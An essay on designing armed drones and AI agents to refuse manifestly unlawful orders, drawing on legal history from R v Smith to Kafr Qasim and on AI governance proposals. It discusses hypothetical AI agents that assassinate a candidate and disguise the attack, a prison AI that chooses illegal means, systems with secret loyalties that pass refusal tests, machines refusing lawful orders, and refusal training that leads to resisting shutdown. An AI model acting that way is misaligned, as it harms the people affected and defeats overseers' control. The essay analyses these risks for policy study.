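# Refusal of manifestly unlawful orders as a design requirement for automated enforcers

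## The duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders

A manifestly unlawful order is one whose criminality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding. International law and the military law of many states require soldiers and police officers to refuse such orders, and courts have convicted people who obeyed them. States now give some of the work of soldiers and police to automated enforcers, which are machines that apply or direct force or coercion for a state, such as armed drones, patrol robots, and AI agents that select people for arrest. This raises the question of whether engineers should build these machines to refuse the orders that a human in the same position would have to refuse.

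Suppose a city's police run a fleet of armed patrol drones. Several hundred people are holding a sit-in on the main square. They are unarmed and have hurt nobody, but they will not leave. The police commander orders the fleet to clear the square with live fire. The commander is the drones' controller, the person who gives them orders, and the people on the square are their subjects, the people they may use force against. Refusal here means deliberately not carrying out the order. It excludes malfunction, such as a drone staying on its pad because its battery is flat, and active resistance, such as a drone turning its gun on the commander.

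Human officers with rifles would have a duty to refuse this order, and each would risk prison for firing. The drones have no duties and cannot be punished, so their response depends on what somebody built into them beforehand. The obvious model for that design is the duty human officers already have.

### Older than Nuremberg

Courts had stated the rule well before Nuremberg, where popular accounts tend to start. In November 1899, during the Second Boer War, Captain Charles Cox was leading a patrol of British troops in the Cape Colony. He believed that a servant named John Dolley knew where a missing bridle was and was refusing to fetch it. Cox told Peter Smith, a policeman in the patrol, to "put a hole through him" if Dolley did not hurry. Smith shot Dolley dead. In *R v Smith* (1900) a special court held that a soldier must obey an order unless it is obviously and decidedly contrary to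 the law of the land or to the well-known customs of the army, and that a soldier who obeys any other order is protected. The court acquitted Smith. Its wording would pass as a statement of the law today, though one hopes the result would be different. The three colonial judges did not find it obvious that a policeman may not kill a servant over a bridle, which shows how much the rule depends on who decides what is obvious.

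The rule is a compromise between two simpler ones. Under absolute liability, a superior's order is no defence for the subordinate who follows it. Insco (2003) gives the example of *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which the US Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for the unlawful seizure of a foreign ship. At the other extreme, a superior's order is a complete defence. Germany's supreme court came close to that position in 1921, at the Leipzig trials of German veterans for First World War crimes. It acquitted Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who had torpedoed the British hospital ship *Dover Castle*, because the German Admiralty had authorised such attacks and he had believed the sinking lawful.

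The same court decided the *Llandovery Castle* case differently. After sinking the hospital ship, the commander of the submarine U-86 ordered his men to fire on the unarmed survivors. Two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, obeyed. The court convicted them, although an appeal later overturned the convictions on the ground that the missing commander bore most of the guilt. Since 1872, German military law had made a subordinate punishable if he knew that an order was criminal, and the order was so plainly criminal that the two officers must have known. The court therefore used obviousness as proof of knowledge, whereas *R v Smith* had treated it as a standard in its own right, asking what a soldier "must or ought to have known". The modern rule uses obviousness in both ways.

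The Allies therefore had no settled rule to adopt in 1945. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* recounts that the body they had set up in 1943 to investigate war crimes had concluded that it could not usefully propose one. An American draft would have let the tribunal treat orders as either a defence or a reason for a milder sentence, but Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter allowed them only as mitigation. The Charter contains no "manifest" test. This hardly mattered for the ministers and generals on trial, since few of them could plausibly plead that they had not understood what they were doing.

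In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission restated in Nuremberg Principle IV that orders do not relieve a person of responsibility, but added the condition "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". This condition protects a soldier acting under compulsion, such as one who will die if he refuses. The manifest test instead covers an honest failure to recognize that an order is criminal.

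The law again allowed for honest error after the High Command Case, a later trial at Nuremberg in which an American tribunal judged senior German officers. According to War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?*, the tribunal held that a soldier may presume his orders lawful unless he has specific knowledge to the contrary, and that he commits no crime by misjudging "disputable legal questions". The US Department of Defense still cites this passage of the judgment in its law of war manual.

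### Kafr Qasim, 1956

The best-known statement of the test comes from an Israeli case in which several officers received the same criminal order on the same afternoon and responded differently.

Kafr Qasim was a village of just under 2,000 people near the border with Jordan. Its inhabitants, Arab citizens of Israel, lived under military government and a permanent night curfew. The curfew began at ten in the evening according to Akevot, an Israeli institute that has published many of the documents, and at nine according to the legal scholar Leora Bilsky (Bilsky, in *Kufr Qassem*). On 29 October 1956, hours before Israel attacked Egypt, the local brigade commander, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, moved the start of the curfew to five in the afternoon. A Border Police battalion under Major Shmuel Malinki was responsible for enforcing it. Malinki later testified that he had asked what to do about civilians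 who returned from work unaware of the change. In Bilsky's account of the testimony, Shadmi answered that he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added in Arabic, "Allah Yerahmo" (God have mercy on them).

Shadmi denied that the question had ever come up. A government commission of inquiry believed him, but the court that later tried Malinki laid much of the responsibility on Shadmi.

Malinki's orders to his own officers are less open to dispute. According to Palquest, he told them to shoot to kill anyone outside after five, with no distinction between men, women, children and people returning from elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases court documents from Kafr Kassem massacre* reports that the trial transcripts, which the army released in July 2022, also contain an explicit order to shoot people who did not know of the curfew. A sergeant told the head of the village about the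 curfew at half past four, when some 400 villagers were at work outside the village.

Lieutenant Gavriel Dahan commanded the platoon at Kafr Qasim. For about an hour, starting at five o'clock, his men stopped people coming home in trucks and carts, ordered them to get down, lined them up and shot them, then shot the wounded who were still moving. They killed 47 people. Akevot counts two more dead, a boy and a man, in the nearby villages of Taybeh and Tira. The villagers count 51 victims, including the unborn child of a woman eight months pregnant and an old man whose heart stopped after he learned of his grandson's death.

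Of the eight officers who received the order, only Dahan carried it out, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre*. Yehuda Frankental refused on his own initiative. Haim Levy, a company commander, left the decision to his platoon commanders, neither refusing nor enforcing the order himself. Nimrod Lampert, then 22 and posted at Kafr Bara, was one of two former officers who confirmed half a century later that Malinki had urged them to shoot civilians (CounterPunch, 2008). Lampert told the newspaper *Haaretz* that it was a directive to "murder people in cold blood", as quoted by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. The Israeli journalist Uri Avnery recalled that commanders in other villages had escorted the returning farmers home (Avnery, in *May Allah have mercy*). There were also deaths in Taybeh and Tira, contrary to some retellings in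 which nobody outside Kafr Qasim was harmed, but most of the officers who could have started a massacre did not.

Levy's testimony is the most awkward evidence for anyone who relies on an order's unlawfulness being obvious to the person who receives it. A questioner at the trial asked him how he could accept an order to kill people who did not know about the curfew. Jerusalem 24 quotes his reply: "Today I find this unreasonable. At the time, I thought it was reasonable."

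A military court tried eleven men of the Border Police and in October 1958 convicted eight, including Malinki and Dahan. The presiding judge, Binyamin Halevy, wrote that the mark of a manifestly unlawful order is a warning that should "wave like a black flag over the given order". He excluded formal illegality and illegality that only legal scholars can detect. Illegality overrides the duty to obey, and exposes the soldier to punishment for obeying, when it "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", provided the eye is not blind and the heart not corrupt. Orbach (2013), in *Black Flag at a Crossroads*, traces the test in large part to the courtroom fight between the two leading lawyers.

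Halevy's distinction applies to the order before him, which was unlawful in two ways. Under the emergency regulations only the military governor could impose a curfew, so Shadmi's change of hours had no legal basis, but a lieutenant could not have known that and had no duty to find out. He did not need to know the regulations to recognize that shooting families on their way home from work was wrong. Dahan also pleaded that he had had no choice, but the court held against him that the other commanders, under the same orders, had found an alternative.

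The sentences for the murders were soon reduced. The trial court had given Malinki 17 years and Dahan 15, but an appeal court cut these to 14 and 10. Further reductions and pardons followed, and all eight men were free by November 1959. Malinki and Dahan both later held official posts. Their superior, Colonel Shadmi, was tried separately and cleared of every charge over the killings. The judges convicted him only of moving the curfew without written authority and imposed a token fine.

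### The test in current law

American courts ask whether a soldier knew that an order was unlawful or, if not, whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the circumstances. The phrase appears in *United States v. Keenan*, a Vietnam case in which a soldier had shot an elderly civilian on a corporal's order. It was also used in the court-martial of Lieutenant William Calley, whose soldiers killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam on 16 March 1968. Calley said that his captain had ordered the killing. The judge told the panel of officers that an order to kill unresisting people in the soldiers' custody was unlawful, and left them to apply the test. They convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the standard was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary intelligence. The US Court of Military Appeals answered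 that on these facts even the dullest soldier must have known that the order was unlawful. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, had known this on the day and had confronted Calley during the killing. The Secretary of the Army nevertheless reduced Calley's sentence on the ground that he had believed he was acting under orders.

States took far longer to agree on an international text. In the 1970s, when they negotiated additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions, a majority opposed a clause limiting the defence of superior orders, for fear of what it would do to discipline. Agreement came with the Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. Under Article 33 an order is no excuse unless three conditions all hold:

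- the person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Because the conditions in Article 33 are cumulative, a soldier has no defence if he knew that the order was criminal, or if everybody else would have known, even if he did not. The article's second paragraph declares orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful in every case, so in practice only people accused of war crimes can use the defence. Article 33 is more lenient than the Nuremberg Charter, under which even a soldier's honest ignorance could only reduce his sentence.

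All these texts regulate when a person may be guilty, but a duty to disobey goes further. In 1996, trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated that individuals have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. The case concerned Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had taken part in the mass shootings after the fall of Srebrenica. The International Committee of the Red Cross included the same duty in its 2005 study of customary international humanitarian law, the unwritten part of the law that limits how wars are fought. Rule 154 reads: "Every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order." Under Rule 155, subordinates who obey an order remain criminally responsible if they knew that the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so.

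The drones on the square are doing police work, where international humanitarian law does not normally apply. A single shooting of protesters may not be a crime under the Rome Statute either, since crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The nearest international standard is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN congress adopted in 1990 and which are not a treaty. Under these principles, police may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. At an assembly that is unlawful but peaceful, they should avoid force or, where they cannot, keep it to the minimum. If someone dies or is seriously injured, an officer who knew that the order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable opportunity to refuse it cannot plead the order as a defence. Governments must also ensure that officers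 who refuse to use force, in compliance with these principles, face no criminal or disciplinary penalty, a protection that Article 33 and the Red Cross rules lack. By this standard, the order to clear the sit-in with live fire is a very clear case of a manifestly unlawful order.

The core of the doctrine is much the same from one country to the next, though states word the test differently. The Italian test, which Sergio (2026) discusses in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, is whether an order is "manifestly criminal". The trials of the Berlin Wall guards showed how hard it is to judge whether an order is manifestly unlawful when a state's own law permits the killing.

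### Why the test is narrow

Members of the US armed forces must obey lawful orders and disobey patently illegal ones, according to a 2018 post for the American Constitution Society. They ordinarily presume that an order is lawful unless it is obviously criminal. In practice, they must refuse to break clear and well-known rules, but nobody should expect them to save the country from orders that are merely unwise or legally contested.

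There are two reasons for drawing the line there. First, an army could not function if each private reviewed every order for legality, and a private who guessed wrong would often endanger the people beside him. Second, a stricter rule would be unfair to the subordinate. A soldier faces a court-martial if he disobeys a lawful order and may face a murder trial if he obeys an unlawful one. He usually has minutes to choose, no lawyer, and far less information than the officer giving the order. It would be harsh to punish him for misjudging a legal question that law professors might also get wrong.

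In *Obeying Orders*, the American legal scholar Mark Osiel (1998) examines how courts decide whether an order is manifestly unlawful. In his account, they consider procedural irregularity in the order, the moral gravity of the act, and the clarity of the legal prohibition. He argues that these criteria often conflict, and that they wrongly flag some orders and miss others that they should catch.

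The German Admiralty's authorisation to attack hospital ships illustrates his criticism. It came from the proper authority through the proper channel, and Neumann went free. Shadmi's change of the curfew was irregular, but that was not what made the killings murder. The police commander's order to the drones could arrive on an authenticated channel with every field of the form filled in, and a check for procedural irregularity would pass it. A check for gravity would stop it, but would also stop some lawful orders, such as an order to shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage.

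Superiors also learn from trials not to state criminal orders openly. Osiel (1999) asks how a court is to convict an officer when, after Nuremberg, such orders take the form of "winks and nods, hints and insinuations". At Kafr Qasim, if Malinki's testimony is true, Shadmi had already done this by answering the decisive question with a prayer for the dead. According to TIME's *Israel*, Malinki repeated the phrase to his company commanders that afternoon. Everyone present could understand what it meant, although the words themselves were only a prayer. A test that considers only the wording of an order is therefore weakest when the person giving it has chosen the words carefully.

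The test is still useful because it gives a clear answer for the lifeboats, My Lai and the sit-in, the cases where obedience does the most harm. Osiel's objections apply to the many less clear cases, such as doubtful strikes and disputed detentions, where the doctrine was never meant to demand refusal.

### What does not carry over to machines

The doctrine acts after people have died, when a court convicts someone in the hope that the next soldier will remember the conviction and hold his fire. Leebaw (2018), in *Justice and the faithless*, studies war crimes trials as attempts to cultivate disobedience. How well this works even on human beings is uncertain. The men convicted over Kafr Qasim were home within about a year of the verdict, and Dithmar and Boldt had their convictions overturned. Minow, in *Living Up to Rules*, examines how far punishing individual soldiers prevents atrocities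 and what else might. Instead of the threat of prosecution, Osiel recommends realistic training with a larger role for military lawyers, which already moves the effort from the courtroom to the time before the order.

Refusal of manifestly unlawful orders has to be designed into a machine. A court can order a drone destroyed, and a manufacturer can retrain its software, but neither step punishes the drone, and the prospect of them won't deter it from firing unless someone has designed it to respond to that prospect. Courts can still punish people, in particular the commander who gave the order. But the duty to disobey exists because commanders do sometimes give such orders, and it relies on the person who must carry them out having something to lose. Replacing a line of officers with drones removes that person.

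Some of the reasons for keeping the test narrow also do not apply to machines. A drone faces no court-martial for a wrong guess, so fairness to the subordinate is no argument for letting it obey in doubtful cases. The argument from discipline still applies and may even be stronger, because a commander can question a reluctant lieutenant but may find it much harder to learn why a machine has stopped. Whoever sets the threshold for machines therefore cannot simply borrow the human one, though this leaves open whether a machine should refuse more or less than a soldier must. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, also warn against applying the soldier's duty to machines without further scrutiny, though their reason is that doing so would leave machines too little room to correct human error.

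They also note a more basic objection, which they trace to the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy, that a soldier or a machine must exercise agency and reason with some nuance to disobey an unlawful order. The wording of the tests lends this some support. Halevy appealed to an eye and a heart, and American courts appeal to a man of ordinary sense. Neither test has to describe the capacity it relies on, because judges can assume that nearly every adult has it, but a designer cannot assume that a drone does. Still, the objection carries less weight against a design requirement than against a finding of guilt. To convict a soldier, a court must establish what he knew or should have known. A city that buys drones needs them not to fire on the sit-in, and whether they in any sense understand why is secondary.

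Human subordinates also differ from one another, and at Kafr Qasim that saved lives. The order reached eight officers, and most of them found a way not to carry it out. A fleet of drones running the same software is closer to many copies of one officer. If the software responds to the order as Frankental did, everyone in the square is safe, but if it responds as Dahan did, no other unit will behave better, and a court will have no example of refusal to show that refusing was possible.

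The duty to disobey must be built into an automated enforcer before its controller gives the order. Its designer must set the trigger, the written or learned condition under which the machine refuses, months or years ahead and without having seen the situation in which the order will be given. The designer can err toward wrongful obedience, where the machine carries out an order it should have refused, or wrongful refusal, where it refuses a lawful order. The designer must also decide in advance how the machine will treat every order it may receive, whereas a court judging a soldier considers one order and can take as long as it needs, which was nine months in Halevy's case.

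## Whether to require refusal at all

A designer needs a trigger for refusal only if the machine is meant to refuse orders, and the city in the example could avoid the problem in two ways. It could buy obedient drones and put a human operator between the commander and the fleet, with the right and the duty to decline an unlawful order. Or it could buy no armed drones and keep sending officers. Either way, the duty to disobey stays with people, whom courts know how to deal with. The argument for building refusal into the machine is that governments will want obedient machines for many jobs, and these machines would remove a check on rulers that exists only because rulers need subordinates.

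### AI henchmen

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make this argument about AI agents in *Law-Following AI*. They define these agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. This definition of loyalty doesn't settle what the agent does when its principal tells it to break the law or would gain if it did. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. An "AI henchman" is just as loyal, but breaks the law whenever doing so benefits the principal on balance.

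A henchman would still obey most laws most of the time, but only because violations might cause trouble for its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would hurt the business far more than a late delivery. Some buyers would like that, since every built-in legal constraint is a burden to the principal. If henchmen are for sale and nothing deters people from buying them, some customers will choose them, and developers will have less reason to build anything else.

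The difference between the two designs matters more inside a government. Fear of prison or a lawsuit can deter a human official but not an automated henchman, so the only remaining deterrent is the punishment its superior might face, and some superiors face little. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a president is absolutely immune from prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers. The dissenting justices thought this might cover an order to kill a rival, though other lawyers dispute that reading.

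O'Keefe and colleagues base a scenario on the dissent. In 2032 a president in a close re-election race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents study his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. They also imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it. A soldier given the same order would have a duty to disobey it, even if no one could prosecute the president.

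In their more mundane prison example, a warden wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner, so he forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute and the medical staff believed the note was real, so in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits the prisoner has nobody to sue. But nobody ordered the agent to break the law. It chose an illegal way to keep discipline, so a machine built only to refuse manifestly unlawful orders would have saved the candidate on the bus but not the prisoner. Part of the case for law-following AI, the wider proposal, therefore does not support the narrower requirement.

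The argument about dictatorship does carry over. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of the army, the police and the bureaucracy, and some of the people who staff them may refuse. If obedient automated enforcers replace those people, the leader no longer has to worry about refusal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this point in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, so anyone who plans to seize power must allow for the chance that these people will refuse to help. AI systems loyal to the leader alone would remove that constraint. The report also describes dangers that refusal would do less to prevent. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve the state, and the system might pass every test of lawful refusal while still being ready to obey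 whoever it secretly serves. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Among other measures, the report recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, a rule that would still help if a refusal mechanism failed.

A coup may need only enough machines to hold the capital for a few days, so refusal could matter even if full automation of a state is a long way off and somebody must still charge the drones. A more serious objection is that a ruler who meant to use the fleet this way would have the refusals removed first. He might succeed, but the requirement would at least make him depend on people again, because he would need engineers willing to do the work, and others would have time to notice.

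### How often people refuse

All this assumes that human subordinates are an effective obstacle to criminal orders, but a good deal of evidence suggests that they are not.

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the usual reason for doubt. In the version he reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told each of 40 men to give another man electric shocks for wrong answers, rising in steps to 450 volts. The victim was an actor and the shocks were fake. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 continued to 450. Critics who later examined the records found that many participants across the experiments had suspected the deception, so the figure may overstate how many would have hurt a stranger.

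The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 could not have had that suspicion. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told nearly 500 mostly middle-aged German policemen that they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, according to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992). Others slipped away or asked for relief once the shooting had begun, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of the men called on to shoot kept going until the battalion had killed about 1,500 people.

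Defendants in the postwar trials often claimed that they would have been killed for refusing. In *Those Who Said "No!"*, David Kitterman (1988) collected documented cases of Germans who had refused to kill civilians or prisoners, and found none in which someone was executed for it. Most suffered no serious consequence. Browning likewise notes that no defendant or defence lawyer could produce a single case of the drastic punishment they all described. Some men may sincerely have feared it, but at Józefów the commander had offered to excuse men from the killing, and very few accepted.

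Yet armed forces have also failed to act when a regime depended on them. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government while several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready. Some militiamen had not reported for duty, and three local party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The official in charge telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and let the police pull back. In Moscow in August 1991, the leaders of a coup wanted the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament, which a large crowd was protecting. The group's officers later said they had declined, and the coup collapsed the next day.

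In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, and a court-martial sent him to prison. Other commanders took the army in despite his refusal, and it killed at least hundreds of people.

Human refusal seems to be uncommon in the ranks, but it can still decide events because the person at the top cannot tell in advance who will refuse. Nobody in Leipzig gave an order to fire, so nobody refused one, but officials had to consider that such an order might fail, or might succeed with consequences they would have to answer for. A ruler with an obedient fleet would not have to weigh those risks. The dismal record of Battalion 101 therefore does little damage to the argument. It shows that society would lose a weak safeguard by replacing men with obedient machines, but also how much it might gain from machines that refused more dependably than those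 men did.

### What controllers stand to lose

Commanders plan on each unit doing its part. Suppose drones are covering a hostage rescue and hold their fire because the software has wrongly classified shooting the gunman as an execution. Officers already inside the building may die, and nobody has time to contest the refusal. The more freely a machine reasons about the law, the more often this is likely to happen. O’Keefe and colleagues concede that an agent relying on its own legal judgement might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that being willing to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order.

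A narrow trigger answers much of this complaint. If the commander knows that the fleet will never fire on an unarmed crowd, he can plan around that as he does around the range of its batteries. This is arguably easier than predicting whether a new lieutenant will refuse an order. A narrow trigger cannot prevent factual mistakes, such as taking a gunman for a prisoner, and how much these matter depends on an error rate that somebody has to measure. Leaving refusal out does not guarantee obedience either. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current training methods give no strong assurance that an advanced agent will keep to any constraint its developers choose, and an instruction to obey is one of those constraints.

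Corrigibility, a machine's disposition to accept being stopped, corrected or retrained by those responsible for it, raises a harder problem. Engineers who train a machine to put its own judgment above its controller's orders may also unintentionally train it to resist being shut down. In principle, a drone can refuse to fire and still land when told to and accept new software. But a machine that accepts retraining from whoever is in charge will also accept retraining that removes its refusals, so perfect corrigibility towards the ruler would defeat the purpose of requiring them. The only solution is to divide authority so that the person who orders the fleet to fire can never change what it refuses.

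Enemies will try to exploit whatever the machine refuses to do. A militia that knows a drone fleet will not attack ambulances can paint a red crescent on an ammunition truck. In domestic policing, gunmen can stand among peaceful protesters. International humanitarian law forbids fighters to feign protected status in order to kill, but some do it anyway, because human soldiers also hold their fire when a target appears protected. Machines may be easier to deceive, since a trick that works on one drone is likely to work on the whole fleet.

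Such tricks work by changing what the machine sees, however, and many of the worst orders are criminal whatever it sees. Examples are an order to shoot prisoners, or to fire on a crowd because it will not leave. An enemy could fake such an order only by breaking into the command channel, and the city would then benefit from a fleet that refused it. Hackers and mutineers would gain far more from capturing machines that obey everything. But judging the order alone has a limit, as Kafr Qasim showed, because a superior can hint at a crime without explicitly ordering it. To catch hints, the machine must also consider its surroundings, which an enemy can stage.

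Requiring refusal also raises a question of authority. Voters elect the people who command the armed forces, but not the software that could stop their orders. In practice, that software gives a share of public power to whoever wrote its conditions for refusal, perhaps an obscure contractor. A democratic legislature has at least voted on the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that constraints taken from law are more legitimate than those taken from a company's values. They recall the anger in early 2024 when Google's image generator declined to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races.

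This answer is good but incomplete, because somebody still has to say what the law means, a problem O'Keefe and colleagues list as unsolved. They ask whether machines that reject a president's reading of the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. They also worry that a single district judge might change the conduct of every law-following agent at once. Both worries shrink as the grounds for refusal narrow, since nobody needs an authoritative interpretation to know that soldiers may not murder prisoners. A private who refuses to take part in such a murder does not usurp the commander-in-chief's powers, because the law requires him to refuse. A legislature could openly require the same of a machine. The objection still applies fully to a manufacturer that secretly adds its own refusals.

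### Keeping the machine out, or a human in

Many people would rather not have such machines at all. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and has the support of more than 200 organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. It holds that machines should not take human life, whatever military advantages they offer. It objects that autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets by "reducing us to data points", in a passage Heller quotes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly argued that a human must decide afresh in each case whether to use lethal force.

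A ban would settle the question of refusal for every machine it covered, but the treaty that the campaign proposes would prohibit only autonomous weapons "that do not allow for meaningful human control". Drones that fire only on a commander's direct order might well remain legal, and so would an AI agent that selects people for arrest, since it is not a weapon. The states that favour a treaty also disagree about what meaningful control requires. Meanwhile, Heller reports that armies in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh have already used weapons that have a fully autonomous mode.

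O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on a general ban on AI agents in government, but they give reasons to doubt it. Citizens would lose the benefits of faster administration, and foreign rivals might use such agents anyway. Officials may also need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones. The argument about rivals is weaker for a police force than for an army, because a city policing a sit-in is not competing with anyone.

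Heller argues that much of the case for a ban depends on comparing machines with an unrealistic soldier, one who sees accurately, reasons well, is unaffected by anger and reliably does what he has decided to do. Real soldiers suffer from bias, exhaustion and rage, especially in combat, and Heller expects machines eventually to comply with international humanitarian law better than human soldiers ever have. He gives compassion little weight because, in his view, the law does not depend on it, and negative emotions such as stress and anger do more harm than compassion does good. He also argues that the machine makes no decisions, since it applies targeting rules that people gave it. When it kills, the people who chose the categories of target have decided to kill.

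Heller is persuasive about the crimes that soldiers commit against orders or without any. A drone will not shoot a farmer in revenge for a mine attack that morning. At the sit-in, however, the commander wants the killing done, and if the machine only carries out what people have decided, as Heller holds, a better machine will clear the square more efficiently. His argument supports taking panic and revenge out of the use of force, but it does not show that obedience is safe. His point about who decides even helps the case for refusal, since people would also have decided in advance that the machine should refuse.

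In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines may be more precise than human soldiers and better at following the law, but still object to autonomous weapons. The laws of war permit soldiers to use force against legitimate targets but do not oblige them to. Soldiers are therefore free to hold back where the law would let them kill, and Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom as fundamental to human dignity and to whatever humanity survives in war. George Orwell, for example, recalled that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a parapet holding up his trousers with both hands, although the man was a lawful target. An autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows.

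This argument counts against a refusing machine nearly as much as against an obedient one. A drone that rejects every manifestly unlawful order would still have shot Orwell's man. A designer could write stricter rules, as armies already do in their rules of engagement, but a rule fixed in advance would protect a man running with loose trousers only if somebody had anticipated that case. In police work, the stricter standard for lethal force leaves less room for this kind of mercy, but there is much more room in arrests. An officer may let a petty offender go with a warning, whereas an AI agent that orders an arrest wherever the law permits one would make a town very unpleasant to live in without giving a single unlawful order.

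There is good reason to keep a human who can refuse. Whether it is enough to put that person in charge of an obedient machine depends first on who the person is. If the only human in control is the police commander who wants the people on the square shot, human control does not protect them. The operator must be someone else, who is free to refuse the commander. Even then, one operator may replace a hundred officers. A ruler who needed a hundred people to fire had to worry about whether each of them would obey, but with an obedient fleet he needs only one loyal person, and he can take his time choosing.

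The operator's position also makes obedience easier. In one variation that Milgram described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the participant did a subsidiary task while another person gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. When two actors posing as fellow participants rebelled in front of the real one, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. An operator who approves targets on a screen leaves the killing to another person or a machine, and may have nobody beside him whose refusal he could follow. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, critics of military AI systems that recommend targets fear that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, leaves the human in control in name only.

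The city can keep a human operator and also use a machine that refuses manifestly unlawful orders. An operator can show mercy, notice that an order makes no sense, and question the commander about it, all of which a machine does badly. A built-in refusal protects people in the square when the operator is frightened or was chosen for his loyalty. Using both costs more and leaves some risk of wrongful refusal, but it makes the designer's task easier. The machine only has to refuse orders that no operator could lawfully have passed on, because a person is there to judge doubtful strikes and arrests.

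## Defining which orders the machine must refuse

If a city decides that its drones should refuse manifestly unlawful orders, someone has to define those orders in a form that software can apply. Software can't apply the courts' wording, such as Halevy's black flag, as it stands. A designer can replace it with a closed list of forbidden acts, a legal test that the machine applies to every order, or a judgement that the machine has learned from examples of what people find shocking. The choice affects how well the commander can foresee a refusal and which criminal orders the machine will still carry out.

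### A list, a test or a learned judgement

A closed list might forbid the drones to fire on people who have surrendered, people in custody, ambulances, or unarmed people who pose no threat. Canada's code of conduct for its forces, which Grimal and Pollard cite, gives mistreating someone who has surrendered and beating a detainee as examples of manifestly unlawful acts, and both could go on the list. A commander can read such a list before an operation and know what the fleet will refuse to do, and that it will do anything else it is ordered to.

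A list doesn't stop unlawful orders that it leaves out. A commander who knows that the list covers only shooting could have the drones stop water and medicine from reaching the sit-in until people collapse. Broader entries could cover such orders, but they would also stop lawful ones. Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, is about as broad as an entry can be, and Grimal and Pollard dismiss his laws as useless for machines whose purpose is to apply lethal force. Even a ban on shooting unarmed people is too broad if a man holding only a phone is about to set off a car bomb with it. An exception for imminent threats to life would let the drones shoot him, but a commander who wants a massacre could then claim that the exception applies.

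A legal test has the machine work through the questions a legal adviser would ask. In an armed conflict, these are whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. For a police drone, the main question is whether lethal force is strictly unavoidable to protect life. This test can cover acts that nobody thought to list, including the blockade of water. Commanders can predict its results where the law is settled and can ask their own lawyers beforehand.

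What the law requires is much harder to predict where it is unsettled, as it often is in war. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, cites a German position that nobody can calculate military advantage in the abstract. States also tend to regard the conduct that turns a civilian into a lawful target as largely undefinable. The machine could instead predict what a court would decide, rather than interpret the law itself. This would give engineers something to measure, but judges often leave part of their real reasoning out of their opinions, and few courts have ruled on the kind of split-second decision a drone would face.

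A legal test also needs a minimum level of seriousness. German soldiers must obey an order to commit a minor regulatory offence, such as parking illegally, and the superior who gave the order bears the responsibility. Without a similar rule, a police drone might refuse an order to land in a no-parking zone while pursuing a gunman.

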